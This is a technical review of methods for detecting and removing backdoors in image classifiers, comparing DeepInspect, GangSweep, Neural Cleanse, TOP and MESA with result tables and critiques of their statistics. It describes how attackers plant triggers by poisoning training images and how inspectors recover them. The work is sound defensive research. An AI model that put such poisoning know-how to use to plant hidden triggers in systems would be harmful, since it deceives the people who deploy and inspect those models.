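The median size is 61.5, and the class with size 14 is 47.5 below it. Over all ten classes, the median distance from 61.5 is 17.5, which gives this class an ordinary anomaly index of 47.5 / 25.9 = 1.8, too low for it to be flagged. Over the five smaller sizes, the median distance is 3.5, which gives the same class a deviation factor of 47.5 / 5.2 = 9.2.

### Results on five backdoored networks

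Chen and colleagues backdoored a digit classifier and a traffic-sign classifier with the BadNets method. They used the Trojan Attack on three networks that take larger images: an object classifier with 1,000 classes and two face recognition networks, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark. They repeated each detection ten times and averaged the results. The deviation factor was above 2 for all five backdoored networks and below 2 for all the clean ones.

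| Network | Classes | Trigger | Attack success rate | Deviation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 4 × 4 square | 100.0% | 3.59 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 4 × 4 square | 98.9% | 3.15 |
| Objects (ResNet-18) | 1,000 | 40 × 40 pixels | 98.3% | 3.82 |
| Faces, square | 2,622 | 7% of image | 99.9% | 6.91 |
| Faces, watermark | 2,622 | 7% of image | 97.4% | 6.68 |

Five networks are too few to establish a low error rate. A detector that missed 45% of backdoored networks would catch all five about 5% of the time. The ten repeats average out the randomness in training the generator, but they don't replace testing more networks.

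Chen and colleagues also varied the size of the white square on traffic signs. DeepInspect detected every backdoor, while Neural Cleanse missed the squares of 2 by 2, 12 by 12 and 16 by 16 pixels. However, Chen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the inverted images so that both methods had the same data. Wang and colleagues had used correctly labelled real images and detected squares of up to 14 by 14 pixels in their own traffic-sign network, so the poor quality of the inverted images may explain the miss at 12 by 12.

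The comparison is fair for an inspector who has no clean images. Chen and colleagues report that DeepInspect and Neural Cleanse performed about equally well when both had clean data. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes DeepInspect's detection as apparently worse than Neural Cleanse's and attributes this to the lack of training data.

### Several target classes

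An attacker can also use one trigger with several target classes. Chen and colleagues did this on MNIST by giving each stamped training image a label picked at random from a set of three, five or seven classes. They counted the attack as successful if the network predicted any class in the set. DeepInspect detected the backdoor with three and five target classes but missed it with seven. Neural Cleanse, again using inverted images, missed it in all three cases.

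A test based on the median assumes that most classes are untargeted. With seven targets out of ten, the median falls among the trigger sizes of the targeted classes. For example, if the targeted classes have trigger sizes from 12 to 18 and the other three have sizes of 60, 62 and 64, the median is 16.5 and the smallest class has a deviation factor of only 1.2. The untargeted classes are now the outliers, but the test does not flag them because their triggers are unusually large.

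The usual form of the one-sided test should fail sooner than this. Its spread is the distance from the median to the middle value of the smaller half, which is roughly the lower quartile. Lancaster University's *An Introduction to Robust Statistics* explains that the interquartile range, which also depends on quartiles, can withstand bad values in only about a quarter of the data if they all lie on the same side. If three targeted classes have values of 12, 13 and 14 and the seven others range from 60 to 66, three of the five smaller values belong to targets, including the middle one. The spread is then so large that the smallest class scores only 0.7.

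DeepInspect still detected backdoors with three and five targets. One possible explanation is that Chen and colleagues used a more robust measure of spread than the usual one, though their description leaves this unclear. Another is that the recovered triggers for the targeted classes differed in size. Because the labels were random, the planted trigger alone did not determine which target class the network predicted, and the generator had to add something to it to reach one particular class 95% of the time.

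Chen and colleagues suggest changing L_trigger so that it accepts several target classes for the same stamped image. This would match how the attack works, but the outlier test would still need most classes to be untargeted so that it has a baseline for comparison.

### Run time

Training a generator takes more time than it saves on networks with few classes. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster than DeepInspect on MNIST (10 classes) and 1.2 times faster on traffic signs (43 classes). DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times faster with 2,622. These figures include the time for model inversion and training the autoencoder.

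DeepInspect is faster on large networks partly because its generator can reuse what it has learned about fooling the network into one class when it works on another, while Neural Cleanse starts a new search for each class. The autoencoder also helps, and Neural Cleanse cannot easily use one because it searches for a mask and a pattern separately. But if Chen and colleagues timed Neural Cleanse's full search, much of DeepInspect's lead would disappear once Neural Cleanse used its shortcut of stopping early for most classes.

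Even with a single generator, the number of classes affects the run time, because the generator has to learn a working trigger for each class and model inversion has to supply images of each class. Guo and colleagues conclude that every method based on trigger reconstruction takes time in proportion to the number of classes. In *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), two of whom also co-wrote *DeepInspect*, list as DeepInspect's drawback that its run time "increases significantly for large models".

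### Repair as a check on the triggers

The outlier test uses only the sizes of the recovered triggers, so it can't show whether they are related to the planted one. Repairing the network provides a partial check. Chen and colleagues stamped 15% of the inverted images with generated triggers for the target class, gave them their correct labels, and retrained the network on these and the other inverted images for ten epochs. If the generated triggers had been unrelated to the attacker's, the attacker's trigger should have kept working after the retraining.

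The planted triggers' success rates fell from 97.4–100% to 7.4–9.7%. Accuracy on clean images rose in three of the five networks and fell by at most 0.7 percentage points in the others. All five deviation factors dropped below 2. With clean images instead of inverted ones, the success rate fell further, to about 3%.

The recovered triggers therefore probably exploit much the same weakness as the planted ones. But retraining alone can weaken a backdoor, and Chen and colleagues report no comparison with networks retrained on unstamped inverted images, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the triggers.

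### A GAN whose discriminator never learns

Chen and colleagues call DeepInspect's generator a conditional GAN. It is conditional because it takes a class label, but its training differs from that of an ordinary GAN, where the discriminator learns alongside the generator. In DeepInspect the discriminator is the suspect model, which Guo and colleagues describe as "fixed, non-trainable". Training is therefore an ordinary minimisation that changes only the generator's weights.

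This makes training simpler, because the generator doesn't have to adapt to a discriminator that keeps changing. But the suspect model can't replace a discriminator, because it was trained to distinguish digits or faces, and none of its outputs gives the probability that an image is real. Chen and colleagues do not explain which probability D_prob stands for. If it is the probability of the target class, L_GAN has the same minimum as L_trigger and only rewards a working trigger a second time. Nothing in the training would then make stamped images look natural, apart from the limit on trigger size.

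The adversarial loss may be dispensable. TrojanVision's *model inspection* module, part of a widely used set of backdoor tools, includes a version of DeepInspect, and its documentation lists a default of zero for a setting named gamma_1. If this is the paper's γ₁, as the name implies, the default version leaves out the adversarial loss.

A similar doubt applies to the claim that the generator learns the probability distribution of triggers. An ordinary GAN learns a distribution from real examples, but the inspector has no real triggers to train the generator on. None of the three losses rewards variety, so the generator can produce the same trigger for a class whatever the noise z is. One trigger per class would be enough to detect a fixed patch, but it would be weak evidence that the generator had recovered all the triggers an attacker might use.

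### Whether the method is black-box

DeepInspect needs access to the suspect model's weights, although Chen and colleagues describe it as black-box and say that an inspector could run it with only API access. To update the generator's weights, the inspector has to pass the gradient of the loss back through the suspect model. Model inversion by gradient descent needs the same gradient. Chen and colleagues criticise Neural Cleanse for needing white-box access, but both methods use gradient descent.

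An inspector can estimate a gradient from scores alone, for example by changing one input value at a time and measuring how the score changes. This takes 3,073 queries for one traffic-sign image, one for the original image and one for each of its 3,072 values, and 150,529 queries for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The generator needs gradients for many images at thousands of training steps. Estimates that change many values at once need fewer queries but are noisier. Guo and colleagues, who also class DeepInspect as black-box, note the assumption that the inspector can query the model an unlimited number of times. Chen and colleagues do not describe any method of estimating gradients or count the queries it would need.

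Zhang and colleagues built a detector that uses only a model's outputs to find the coloured polygon and photo filter triggers in the TrojAI competition. They found that whether a polygon set off a backdoor depended heavily on its size and colour, but little on its exact shape and position. Their detector therefore pastes squares in nine sizes and up to four random colours at a few fixed positions, and counts how often the model's prediction changes with high confidence. If no square works, it tries five known filters. The detector achieved an AUROC of 0.90 on 288 models and took about 22 minutes per model.

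That search needs no gradients because it has so few possibilities to try, but this also means that it can't find a trigger outside its list of shapes and filters. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range by generating candidate triggers within broad templates of known attacks. It guides the search with a smoothed version of the attack success rate and runs the model only forwards. DeepInspect assumes less about the form of the trigger than either method, but in practice it needs the model's weights.

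### What the hinge does to the size signal

Neural Cleanse keeps shrinking the trigger as long as the trigger still works. DeepInspect stops penalizing the trigger's size once its L1 norm falls below the threshold, because the hinge loss is then zero. Chen and colleagues also use the hinge loss, instead of the L1 norm, as the measure of size in the outlier test, so all triggers below the threshold count as equally small.

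The ten invented sizes above show how much depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Sizes after the hinge | Deviation factor of smallest class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14, 55, 58, 59, 61, 62, 90, 95, 110, 140 | 9.2 |
| 40 | 0, 15, 18, 19, 21, 22, 50, 55, 70, 100 | 4.1 |
| 60 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 30, 35, 50, 80 | 0.7 |
| 70 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 20, 25, 40, 70 | undefined |

At a threshold of 40 the backdoor still stands out, though less clearly. At 60 it and three untargeted classes all score zero. At 70 the median and the median absolute deviation are both zero, so computing the deviation factor would require dividing by zero. According to Statistics By Jim, the median absolute deviation can be zero when at least half the values are equal. The table also doesn't show that the target class's own trigger may grow towards the threshold, because training doesn't reward the generator for making triggers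 any smaller than that.

A suitable threshold is larger than the recovered version of the planted trigger and smaller than the triggers that untargeted classes need, but the inspector knows neither size in advance. Chen and colleagues leave the choice to the inspector and don't report the values they used.

They report that trigger sizes for untargeted classes varied less than in Neural Cleanse, and they think this makes detection more reliable. The smaller variation may reflect the method more than the suspect model. The same generator produced every trigger and the same threshold applied to each, and either could make the sizes more alike. A narrower spread raises the deviation factor of any class that stands out.

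Chen and colleagues assume that the sizes follow a normal distribution, which gives their cutoff a significance level of 5%. As with Neural Cleanse, the clean face networks don't fit that assumption. If they did, about 60 of the 2,622 classes should have exceeded the cutoff, but apparently none did.

### A later test

In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared DeepInspect with other detectors in a shared codebase, using ten backdoored models for each of eight attacks. For each attack, they averaged the anomaly index of the target class. Neural Cleanse's average exceeded the cutoff of 2 on six attacks, including BadNets, where it was 3.08. DeepInspect's averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.76, with 0.54 on BadNets.

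These scores are lower than they may look, because at least half the classes in any network score 0.67 or more on this index. On seven of the eight attacks, the target class scored below that on average, so its trigger size was close to the median and did not stand out.

The generator did find a small trigger. The planted BadNets patch was 3 by 3 pixels, with a mask norm of 9, and DeepInspect's recovered mask had an average norm of 9.65. Neural Cleanse found a smaller one, with a norm of 4.98, that also overlapped more with the planted patch. DeepInspect's trigger still did not stand out, so the triggers it found for untargeted classes must have been similar in size or have varied widely.

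Pang and colleagues tested their own version of DeepInspect, which differs from the original. It adds a mask, and its "sample dataset ratio" of 0.1 suggests that it used a tenth of a real dataset instead of inverted images. It took about 410 seconds per model, compared with 1,800 for Neural Cleanse, whereas Chen and colleagues had found DeepInspect to be the slower of the two on networks with few classes. The low scores may therefore come partly from the changes or from unsuitable settings. But real images should have made the task easier, and the original result rests on only five backdoored networks.

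## Generating a perturbation for each image

Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect look for one change that works on every image. *GangSweep* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2020) instead gives the generator the clean image as input, so it can produce a different perturbation for each one. If the generator still produces almost the same pattern for very different images, the suspect model probably contains a planted trigger.

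GangSweep also drops the comparison of trigger sizes. A penalty keeps the perturbations small during training, but the inspector then judges a class by whether its perturbations work on other images and how they change the model's scores.

### Training the generators

The inspector trains one generator for each class, treating that class as the hypothetical target t. The generator G is a residual network (ResNet), a common design in which layers add corrections to their input. For a clean image x it outputs G(x), an array of the same dimensions with values scaled to between 0 and 1. The stamped input is

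x' = x + G(x)

G(x) has no negative values, so the generator can brighten pixels but not darken them. This suits a white square better than a dark trigger.

A margin loss measures how far the target class trails the most probable other class:

L_adv = max(0, max f(x'; i) − f(x'; t)), where the inner maximum covers all classes i other than t

If the suspect model gives class t a probability of 0.2 and some other class 0.7, the loss is 0.5. It falls to zero as soon as t takes the lead, so the generator gains nothing by making the model more confident. The other term is the average L2 norm of the perturbation, and the generator minimises

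L = L_pert + α · L_adv

The weight α starts at 2. After that, it is 1/2 whenever L_pert is larger than L_adv and 2 whenever L_pert is smaller, so training alternates between shrinking the perturbation and making it more effective.

The switching rule makes sense only if the two terms have similar scales. But a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, while a white 3 by 3 square on a black colour image has an L2 norm of √27, or about 5.2. If the loss were computed as written, a generator that output nothing would have a lower loss (at most 2) than one that produced the square. The generators did produce squares, so Zhu and colleagues may have rescaled one of the terms without saying so, or training may have stopped at a local minimum.

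They call GangSweep a GAN, but like DeepInspect it has no trained discriminator. The same form of generator and margin loss appear in AdvGAN, an attack from Xiao, Li and colleagues' *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018). AdvGAN also trained a discriminator to keep the altered images realistic. When Xiao and colleagues used only the L2 norm and the margin loss, as GangSweep does, the attack success rate on MNIST fell from 98.3% to 86.2%. The lack of a trained discriminator also weakens the claim that GangSweep's generator learns a distribution, as it does for DeepInspect.

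### Why similar perturbations are suspicious

In one MNIST test, the attacker's trigger was in the lower right corner and the target class was 8. Given a picture of a 2 and a picture of a 6, the generator for class 8 produced almost identical perturbations that resembled the trigger, since one small pattern works on all images for the target class. The generator for class 0, an untargeted class, produced two very different perturbations. Turning a 2 into a 0 takes different strokes from turning a 6 into a 0, so a generator for an untargeted class does better by adapting to each image.

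Zhu and colleagues argue that ordinary methods of making adversarial perturbations don't reveal this. They planted a white 3 by 3 square in a CIFAR-10 network, with deer as the target class, and compared the perturbations that four methods produced for two pictures of cars. Besides their own generator they used:

- L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, which minimises a weighted sum of the squared L2 distance from the original image and the classification loss.
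- The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which finds smaller perturbations than earlier methods.
- The basic iterative method (BIM), which, as *Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains, moves every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, clips the result so that it stays near the original, and repeats.

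These three produced what looked like random noise, different for each car. The generator produced two similar patterns that looked like the planted square.

The comparison was not fair, because the three older methods had an L2 limit of 0.1. On the scale that Carlini and Wagner use, turning a single grey pixel from black to white is a change of 1. Within the limit, a method that changed only a 3 by 3 square could raise all 27 colour values by only about 5/255 each, so none of the three could have drawn the white square. They also work on one image at a time, whereas the generator trains on the whole set of images, which favours patterns that many images share. Neural Cleanse also optimises one mask over many images, so the result is weak evidence of any advantage of a generator over that method.

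### Persistence without a generator

Ordinary gradient methods can reveal a backdoor by finding perturbations that carry over from one image to another. In *TOP*, Huster and Ekwedike (2021) make an adversarial perturbation for each image in a small clean set, add it to every image in the set and count how often the predicted class changes. They tested small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, which contains grey images of clothing, with perturbations concentrated in a few pixels. The perturbations changed 8% of predictions in a clean network and between 30% and 81% in four backdoored ones.

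The two highest shares, 79% and 81%, came from triggers that don't add a fixed pattern. One of these reflects three pixels around their average values, which turns bright pixels dark and dark pixels bright. Persistence across images is therefore not limited to patches.

On the image rounds of TrojAI, Huster and Ekwedike got a stronger signal from the share of predictions that changed to the most common class. *TOP*'s AUROC was 0.87, 0.85 and 0.83 in the first three rounds, after calibration on models known to be clean or backdoored. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a related finding that a backdoored model classifies a disproportionate number of clean images as the target class when they are perturbed.

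An inspector without reference models needs some other way to decide how much persistence is too much. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, derive a threshold for models with two classes. They draw two images at random from one class and find a minimal perturbation that changes the label of each. Let P_both be the probability that each perturbation also works on the other image, and P_neither the probability that neither does. The remaining cases, in which only one perturbation carries over, split evenly by symmetry. The probability that a given image's perturbation works on the other, which they call expected transferability, is then

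P_both + (1 − P_both − P_neither) / 2 = 1/2 + (P_both − P_neither) / 2

It exceeds 1/2 exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer. In a clean model, two images usually need different minimal perturbations, so P_neither is large. In a backdoored model, a pattern close to the trigger may be the minimal perturbation for both images.

With 20 clean images per class and the threshold of 1/2, Xiang and colleagues found every target class in 239 of 250 backdoored two-class models. On 145 clean models, they raised no false alarms when searching for faint additive patterns and 14 when searching for patches. An outlier test can't work with two classes because there are too few untargeted classes to form a baseline. The L1 norms of recovered masks also differed too much between datasets for a single size threshold to work.

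GangSweep uses a threshold of 90%, which Zhu and colleagues do not derive. The derived value of 1/2 would probably be too low for GangSweep, because a generator trained on all the images at once is likely to produce perturbations that carry over to some extent even in a clean model.

### From perturbations to a verdict

To measure persistence, the inspector picks random images from each source class, generates a perturbation for one of them and adds it to the others from the same class. The share that the suspect model then assigns to class t is the persistence:

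P(f(x + G(x_c)) = t), where x_c is the image that supplied the perturbation

This test requires a pattern that works on many images, so GangSweep misses targeted poisoning of single images, as Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) found in *CLEAR*.

If no class reaches 90%, GangSweep declares the model clean. Otherwise it computes two statistics from the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. Writing φ(x) for the list of logits, they are

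shift variance V = var(φ(x') − φ(x))

shift distance D = max φ(x') − max φ(x)

The variance is low if the perturbations change the logits similarly for every image. The formula doesn't specify that the variance is taken across images, but the argument only works if it is. The distance D is the highest logit after the perturbation minus the highest logit before it. Suppose the highest logit for a clean traffic sign is 12. If the stamped image gives the target class a logit of 30, D is 18. For an untargeted class, the perturbation may only just put that class in the lead, with a logit of 5, so D is −7. Since the margin loss is zero once the target class leads, a large D means that the model reacted much more strongly than was needed to reach zero loss. That fits a planted response better than an accidental weakness.

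GangSweep converts V and D into z-scores, which are calculated from the median and the median absolute deviation, like the anomaly index, but keep their sign. It averages the two z-scores and flags a class if the average is above 2.

Zhu and colleagues tested each signal separately on three networks, one trained on ten ImageNet classes. Each entry below gives the index, if there is one, and the classes flagged.

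| Network | Target | Triggers | Persistence | Shift distance | Shift variance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8.1 (1, 7) | 1.37 (none) | 4.39 (1) |
| Traffic signs | 37 | 2 | 37 | 7.47 (37) | 2.09 (38) | 3.63 (37) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 4 | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 4.37 (4) | 1.48 (none) | 2.27 (4) |

Persistence alone was not enough on CIFAR-10, because it also flagged three classes the attacker had not targeted. In the ImageNet network, it flagged the target class even though the attacker's trigger worked on only 76.8% of images, so the generated perturbation was evidently more reliable than the trigger.

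### How much the variance adds

The printed formula for the combined index has a sign problem. A target class should have low variance, which gives it a negative z-score, so averaging the two scores as printed would lower its index. Zhu and colleagues must have reversed the sign to get a positive index for low variance, but they don't mention doing so.

The sign turns out to matter little, because the variance contributed almost nothing. If the combined index is the average of the two scores, the variance score is twice the combined index minus the distance score:

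traffic signs: 2 × 3.63 − 7.47 = −0.21

CIFAR-10: 2 × 2.27 − 4.37 = 0.17

This calculation assumes that both published indices belong to the target class and come from the same runs. If so, the target's variance was within about a fifth of a robust standard deviation of the median in both networks. With the sign reversed, the traffic-sign target had slightly more variance than the median class. The same calculation is unreliable for the ImageNet network because the distance score of 8.1 could belong to either flagged class. Variance alone did not identify the target in any of the three networks, and on traffic signs it flagged the wrong class.

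Averaging with an uninformative score roughly halves the index, but it also reduces false alarms. Suppose the two scores of an untargeted class are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.71, so a cutoff of 2 is 2.83 standard deviations above the mean. With 43 classes, the probability of at least one false alarm is then about 10%, compared with 63% for a single score with the same cutoff. Using shift distance alone with a cutoff of 2.83 would also give 10%. The traffic-sign target would score 2.6 times that cutoff, whereas its combined index is only 1.8 times the cutoff of 2.

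### Larger and more transparent triggers

Zhu and colleagues tested five backdoored networks: the digit, traffic-sign, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and a face network with 2,622 classes. They report that every backdoored network scored above 2 and every clean one below, although their score chart omits the face network.

They then used the logo of the Firefox web browser as the trigger on traffic signs and varied it. In one experiment they enlarged the logo from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. In another the logo covered the whole image, and they made it increasingly transparent.

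| Trigger | GangSweep index | Neural Cleanse index |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 logo | 8.66 | 2.56 |
| 8 × 8 logo | 5.91 | 2.21 |
| 12 × 12 logo | 8.47 | 1.8 |
| 16 × 16 logo | 2.55 | 1.6 |
| Full image, transparency 0.1 | 8.47 | 5.47 |
| Full image, transparency 0.2 | 6.75 | 3.06 |
| Full image, transparency 0.4 | 3.35 | 1.8 |
| Full image, transparency 0.6 | 2.10 | 1.6 |

GangSweep flagged the right class in all eight cases, while Neural Cleanse missed it in four. At a transparency of 0.2, Neural Cleanse also flagged an untargeted class. These results are what one would expect if GangSweep no longer depends on a small trigger. However, GangSweep's index fell to 2.55 for the largest logo and to 2.10, barely above the cutoff, for the most transparent one. Each index is an average of ten runs, and without the spread it is unclear how many of the runs averaging 2.10 would have missed the backdoor.

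The averaging may account for some of that lost margin. If the variance contributed as little here as in the other two networks, shift distance alone would have scored about 5.1 and 4.2. Trigger size may also still have an indirect effect, because when the planted trigger is large, the L2 penalty can push the generator towards a smaller perturbation that isn't the trigger, and the model may react less strongly to it.

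The index in the table does not fall steadily with size, which suggests that it varies considerably between networks. The values 8.47, 1.8 and 1.6 appear in both experiments, although the triggers and target classes differ. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. The meaning of "transparency" is also unclear. If it is 1 − m in the stamping formula, a logo with a transparency of 0.1 hides nearly all of the traffic sign, and few attackers would use it.

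### Several triggers at once

An attacker can plant several triggers for the same target class. Zhu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with white squares in the corners. When both bottom corners of each stamped image had a square, GangSweep recovered both squares, but Neural Cleanse recovered only the one on the right. When each stamped image had a square in one of those corners, chosen at random, GangSweep again recovered both, while Neural Cleanse found an unrelated pattern elsewhere.

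They attribute this to the generator's ability to learn a whole distribution of triggers. But the margin loss is zero once one square works, so drawing another doesn't reduce it. The choice of norm offers a simpler explanation. Suppose that two squares at half strength affect the model as much as one at full strength. The L1 penalty is then the same for both options, but the L2 penalty for the pair is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 times that for the single square, so spreading the change over every available trigger lowers it. Nobody has tested this explanation on GangSweep, for example by training it with an L1 penalty.

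As with DeepInspect, repairing the networks gives some evidence that the recovered patterns are relevant to the backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on correctly labelled images carrying the generated perturbations, the attack success rate fell from 99.0% to 0.44%, compared with 7.8% after repair with Neural Cleanse's trigger. However, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Isolate Trigger* that retraining against random images can also cut the rate to below 30% when the target class is known, so such a drop alone is not strong evidence.

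In a harder case, the attacker had flipped randomly chosen images horizontally, which moves the trigger to the other side. Repair with Neural Cleanse's pattern left an attack success rate of 74.9%, while repair with GangSweep's left 0.6%, a difference that retraining alone can't explain.

### Clean images and running time

GangSweep needs no training data, but unlike DeepInspect it needs clean images, because it generates each perturbation from one. Zhu and colleagues call this a small validation set, but they list 10,000 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 12,630 for traffic signs, which are the complete test sets. Their smallest set had 1,000 images for ten classes. They don't report how detection changes with fewer images, so it is unknown whether the method would work with the 20 per class that Xiang and colleagues used. Zhu and colleagues also criticise Neural Cleanse for relying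 on training data, but Neural Cleanse doesn't need it either.

GangSweep took 913 seconds to check a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 653 for Neural Cleanse. On the face network it was 8.3 times faster than Neural Cleanse, partly because each generator needs fewer than 15 passes through the images. It still has to train 2,622 generators for that network, compared with one for DeepInspect.

### A later comparison

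Sun and colleagues compared their detector with GangSweep and Neural Cleanse. They report each method's true positive rate, which is the share of target classes it identified, and its accuracy over all classes. Accuracy can mislead when there are many classes. With one target among 43 traffic-sign classes, a detector that flagged nothing would be about 97.7% accurate.

| Attack | GangSweep, true positive rate | Neural Cleanse, true positive rate |
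|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Digits, stripes over the whole image | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Traffic signs, patch | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Traffic signs, stripes over the whole image | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Faces, coloured square over facial features | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Faces, a smile as the trigger | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The results for stripes support dropping the size test. GangSweep found most of these backdoors and Neural Cleanse very few. On digits, though, GangSweep's accuracy with stripes was only 0.53, so many of its alarms were false, and its recovered triggers changed the label of just 6% of images, compared with 81% on traffic signs.

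GangSweep did worse than Neural Cleanse on faces, where the triggers overlapped with the features the network uses to recognise people. Sun and colleagues found that reconstruction methods tend to draw parts of the target person's face there instead of the trigger. GangSweep was faster throughout, taking 12 seconds per image on traffic signs and 57 on faces, while Neural Cleanse took 75 and 250.

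## The attacker's trigger and other patterns that work

An inspector who finds a working pattern has not necessarily found the attacker's trigger. Searches on backdoored networks can return patterns much smaller than the planted one, and searches on clean networks sometimes find small working patterns too. A pattern that makes the suspect model predict a chosen class can be any of four things:

| Pattern | Where it comes from | Effect on detection | Effect on repair |
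|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's trigger | The attacker stamped it on training images | Reveals the backdoor | The best pattern to retrain on |
| Alternative trigger | A side effect of the planted backdoor | Reveals the backdoor | May keep working after the attacker's trigger fails |
| Adversarial perturbation | A weakness of ordinary networks | Can cause false alarms | Can make a good repair look like a failure |
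| Natural backdoor | Regularities in clean training data | Causes false alarms | Survives most methods that remove planted backdoors |

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) point out in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* that a stamped image is itself an adversarial example, because it has been altered in a way that makes the model misclassify it. Unlike a trigger, an ordinary adversarial perturbation exploits a weakness that nobody planted.

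Most adversarial perturbations suit one image, but some work on many. *BackWeak* (2025) describes a universal adversarial perturbation as a single vector v, no larger than a set limit, for which

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

where k(x) is the class the model predicts for image x. If δ is 0.1, adding v changes the prediction for at least 90% of images. The definition doesn't require the new predictions to agree. A natural backdoor, as Tao and colleagues define it, sends images to one particular class. It can use any fixed transformation, including a visible patch, as long as a person would still recognise the original object.

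The pattern a search finds depends on what the model responds to most strongly. In *Universal Soldier* (2023), a search with no limit on mask size, run on a backdoored MNIST network, tended to return the trigger for the target class and typical features of the digit for the other classes. The target digit's own features would also have worked, but the model responded more strongly to the trigger. The search can go wrong if the attacker makes the trigger resemble ordinary features. Sun and colleagues argue in *Isolate Trigger* that inspectors should therefore try to recover the trigger precisely, although earlier work had found that patterns quite unlike the trigger could be used to identify the target class and repair the model.

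### A set of working triggers

In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a 3 by 3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 network and searched for it many times from different random starting points. The searches returned different patterns, which together formed a continuous region in the space of all 3 by 3 patches. Many had a higher attack success rate than the planted trigger. The network had generalised from the one pattern in its training data, much as it generalises from particular photographs of cats to other cats.

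One working trigger is enough to detect a backdoor. Repair is harder, because a model retrained to ignore one recovered trigger may still respond to the attacker's trigger. Qiao and colleagues therefore wanted a generator that produces the whole range of working triggers, so that retraining would include the attacker's trigger even though the inspector can't tell which one it is.

An ordinary GAN would need examples of working triggers to learn this range, but the inspector has none and even the attacker has only one. The inspector can test any patch by stamping it on images and running the model, but there are too many patches to test them all. A 3 by 3 colour patch has 27 values, so even with only two levels per value there are 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible patches.

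### How MESA learns the range without examples

Qiao and colleagues' method, the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA), trains several small generators, each with its own threshold β for F(x). F(x) is the average probability that the suspect model assigns to the candidate target class when images carry trigger x. It replaces the attack success rate, which has no useful gradient. The generator with threshold 0.8 should produce all triggers for which F is above 0.8, each equally often, and the generator with threshold 0.5 should cover a wider set that includes those.

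Together these sets approximate F in steps. With ten thresholds, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, a trigger with F = 0.73 belongs to the seven sets with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7. Dividing that count by ten gives 0.7, which is within one step of the true value. More thresholds make the steps smaller. To get this count from the generators' output, the inspector has to weight each generator by the volume of its set, because a generator that covers a large set produces any particular trigger less often.

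Each generator G turns random numbers z into a trigger and minimises

L = max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α · Î

The first term is a hinge loss like DeepInspect's, but it depends on how well the trigger works instead of on its size. With β at 0.8, a trigger that scores 0.6 adds 0.2 to the loss. Once its triggers pass the threshold, the generator can reduce the loss further only through the second term, which falls as the triggers become more varied.

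Variety here means entropy, which is highest when the generator spreads its output evenly over the permitted set. Entropy is hard to measure directly for patches with 27 values. Qiao and colleagues instead estimate the mutual information between the random input and the trigger, which measures how much one reveals about the other. They train a second network, the statistics network T, to give high scores to triggers paired with the random numbers that produced them and low scores to mismatched pairs:

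Î = average of T over matching pairs − log(average of eᵀ over mismatched pairs)

Î rises when different values of z give different triggers, because T can then tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. If the generator produces the same trigger for every z, the pairs look alike and Î can't rise above zero. Qiao and colleagues treat mutual information as equal to entropy because z fully determines the trigger. This equality doesn't strictly hold for continuous values, where the mutual information would be infinite, so Î is better seen as a practical reward for variety than as a measurement of entropy.

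The weight α controls how varied the generator's triggers are. With β = 0.8, the generator produced only a few distinct triggers at α = 0, while at α = 10 its triggers varied so much that many failed. Qiao and colleagues used α = 0.1 for their main tests. They also compared generators with thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 and found that the wider sets of triggers mostly contained the narrower ones, as the staircase requires. For repair, they did not compute the mixing weights and used either a single generator or three mixed in roughly equal shares.

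Unlike DeepInspect and GangSweep, MESA is therefore designed to learn a distribution of triggers, at least for triggers of a fixed size.

### Tests on 51 triggers

There are 512 ways to colour a 3 by 3 patch black and white. Qiao and colleagues treated patterns as equivalent if rotation, flipping or colour inversion turned one into the other, which left 51. They planted each in a separate CIFAR-10 network by stamping it at random positions on 1% of the training images.

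Qiao and colleagues ran MESA on all ten classes of each network to find the target class. The recovered triggers had an average success rate above 94.3% for the true target in every network, and below 5.8% for every other class. This gap is wide enough that no outlier test is needed. They report no tests on clean networks, but the untargeted classes provide 459 comparisons in which no small trigger worked.

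They then retrained each network on images carrying generated triggers and correct labels, and tested whether the attacker's trigger still worked:

| Patterns used for retraining | Success of the attacker's trigger afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 92.3% to 99.8% |
| One recovered trigger | 2.4% to 51.4% |
| Many triggers from MESA (β = 0.9) | 1.2% to 5.9% |

MESA averaged 3.4%, close to the 2.4% from retraining on the attacker's own trigger. With a single recovered trigger, results varied greatly between runs, especially for certain planted patterns. This single-trigger method was a simplified Neural Cleanse that searched for a 3 by 3 patch without a mask, so the comparison isolates the benefit of using many triggers.

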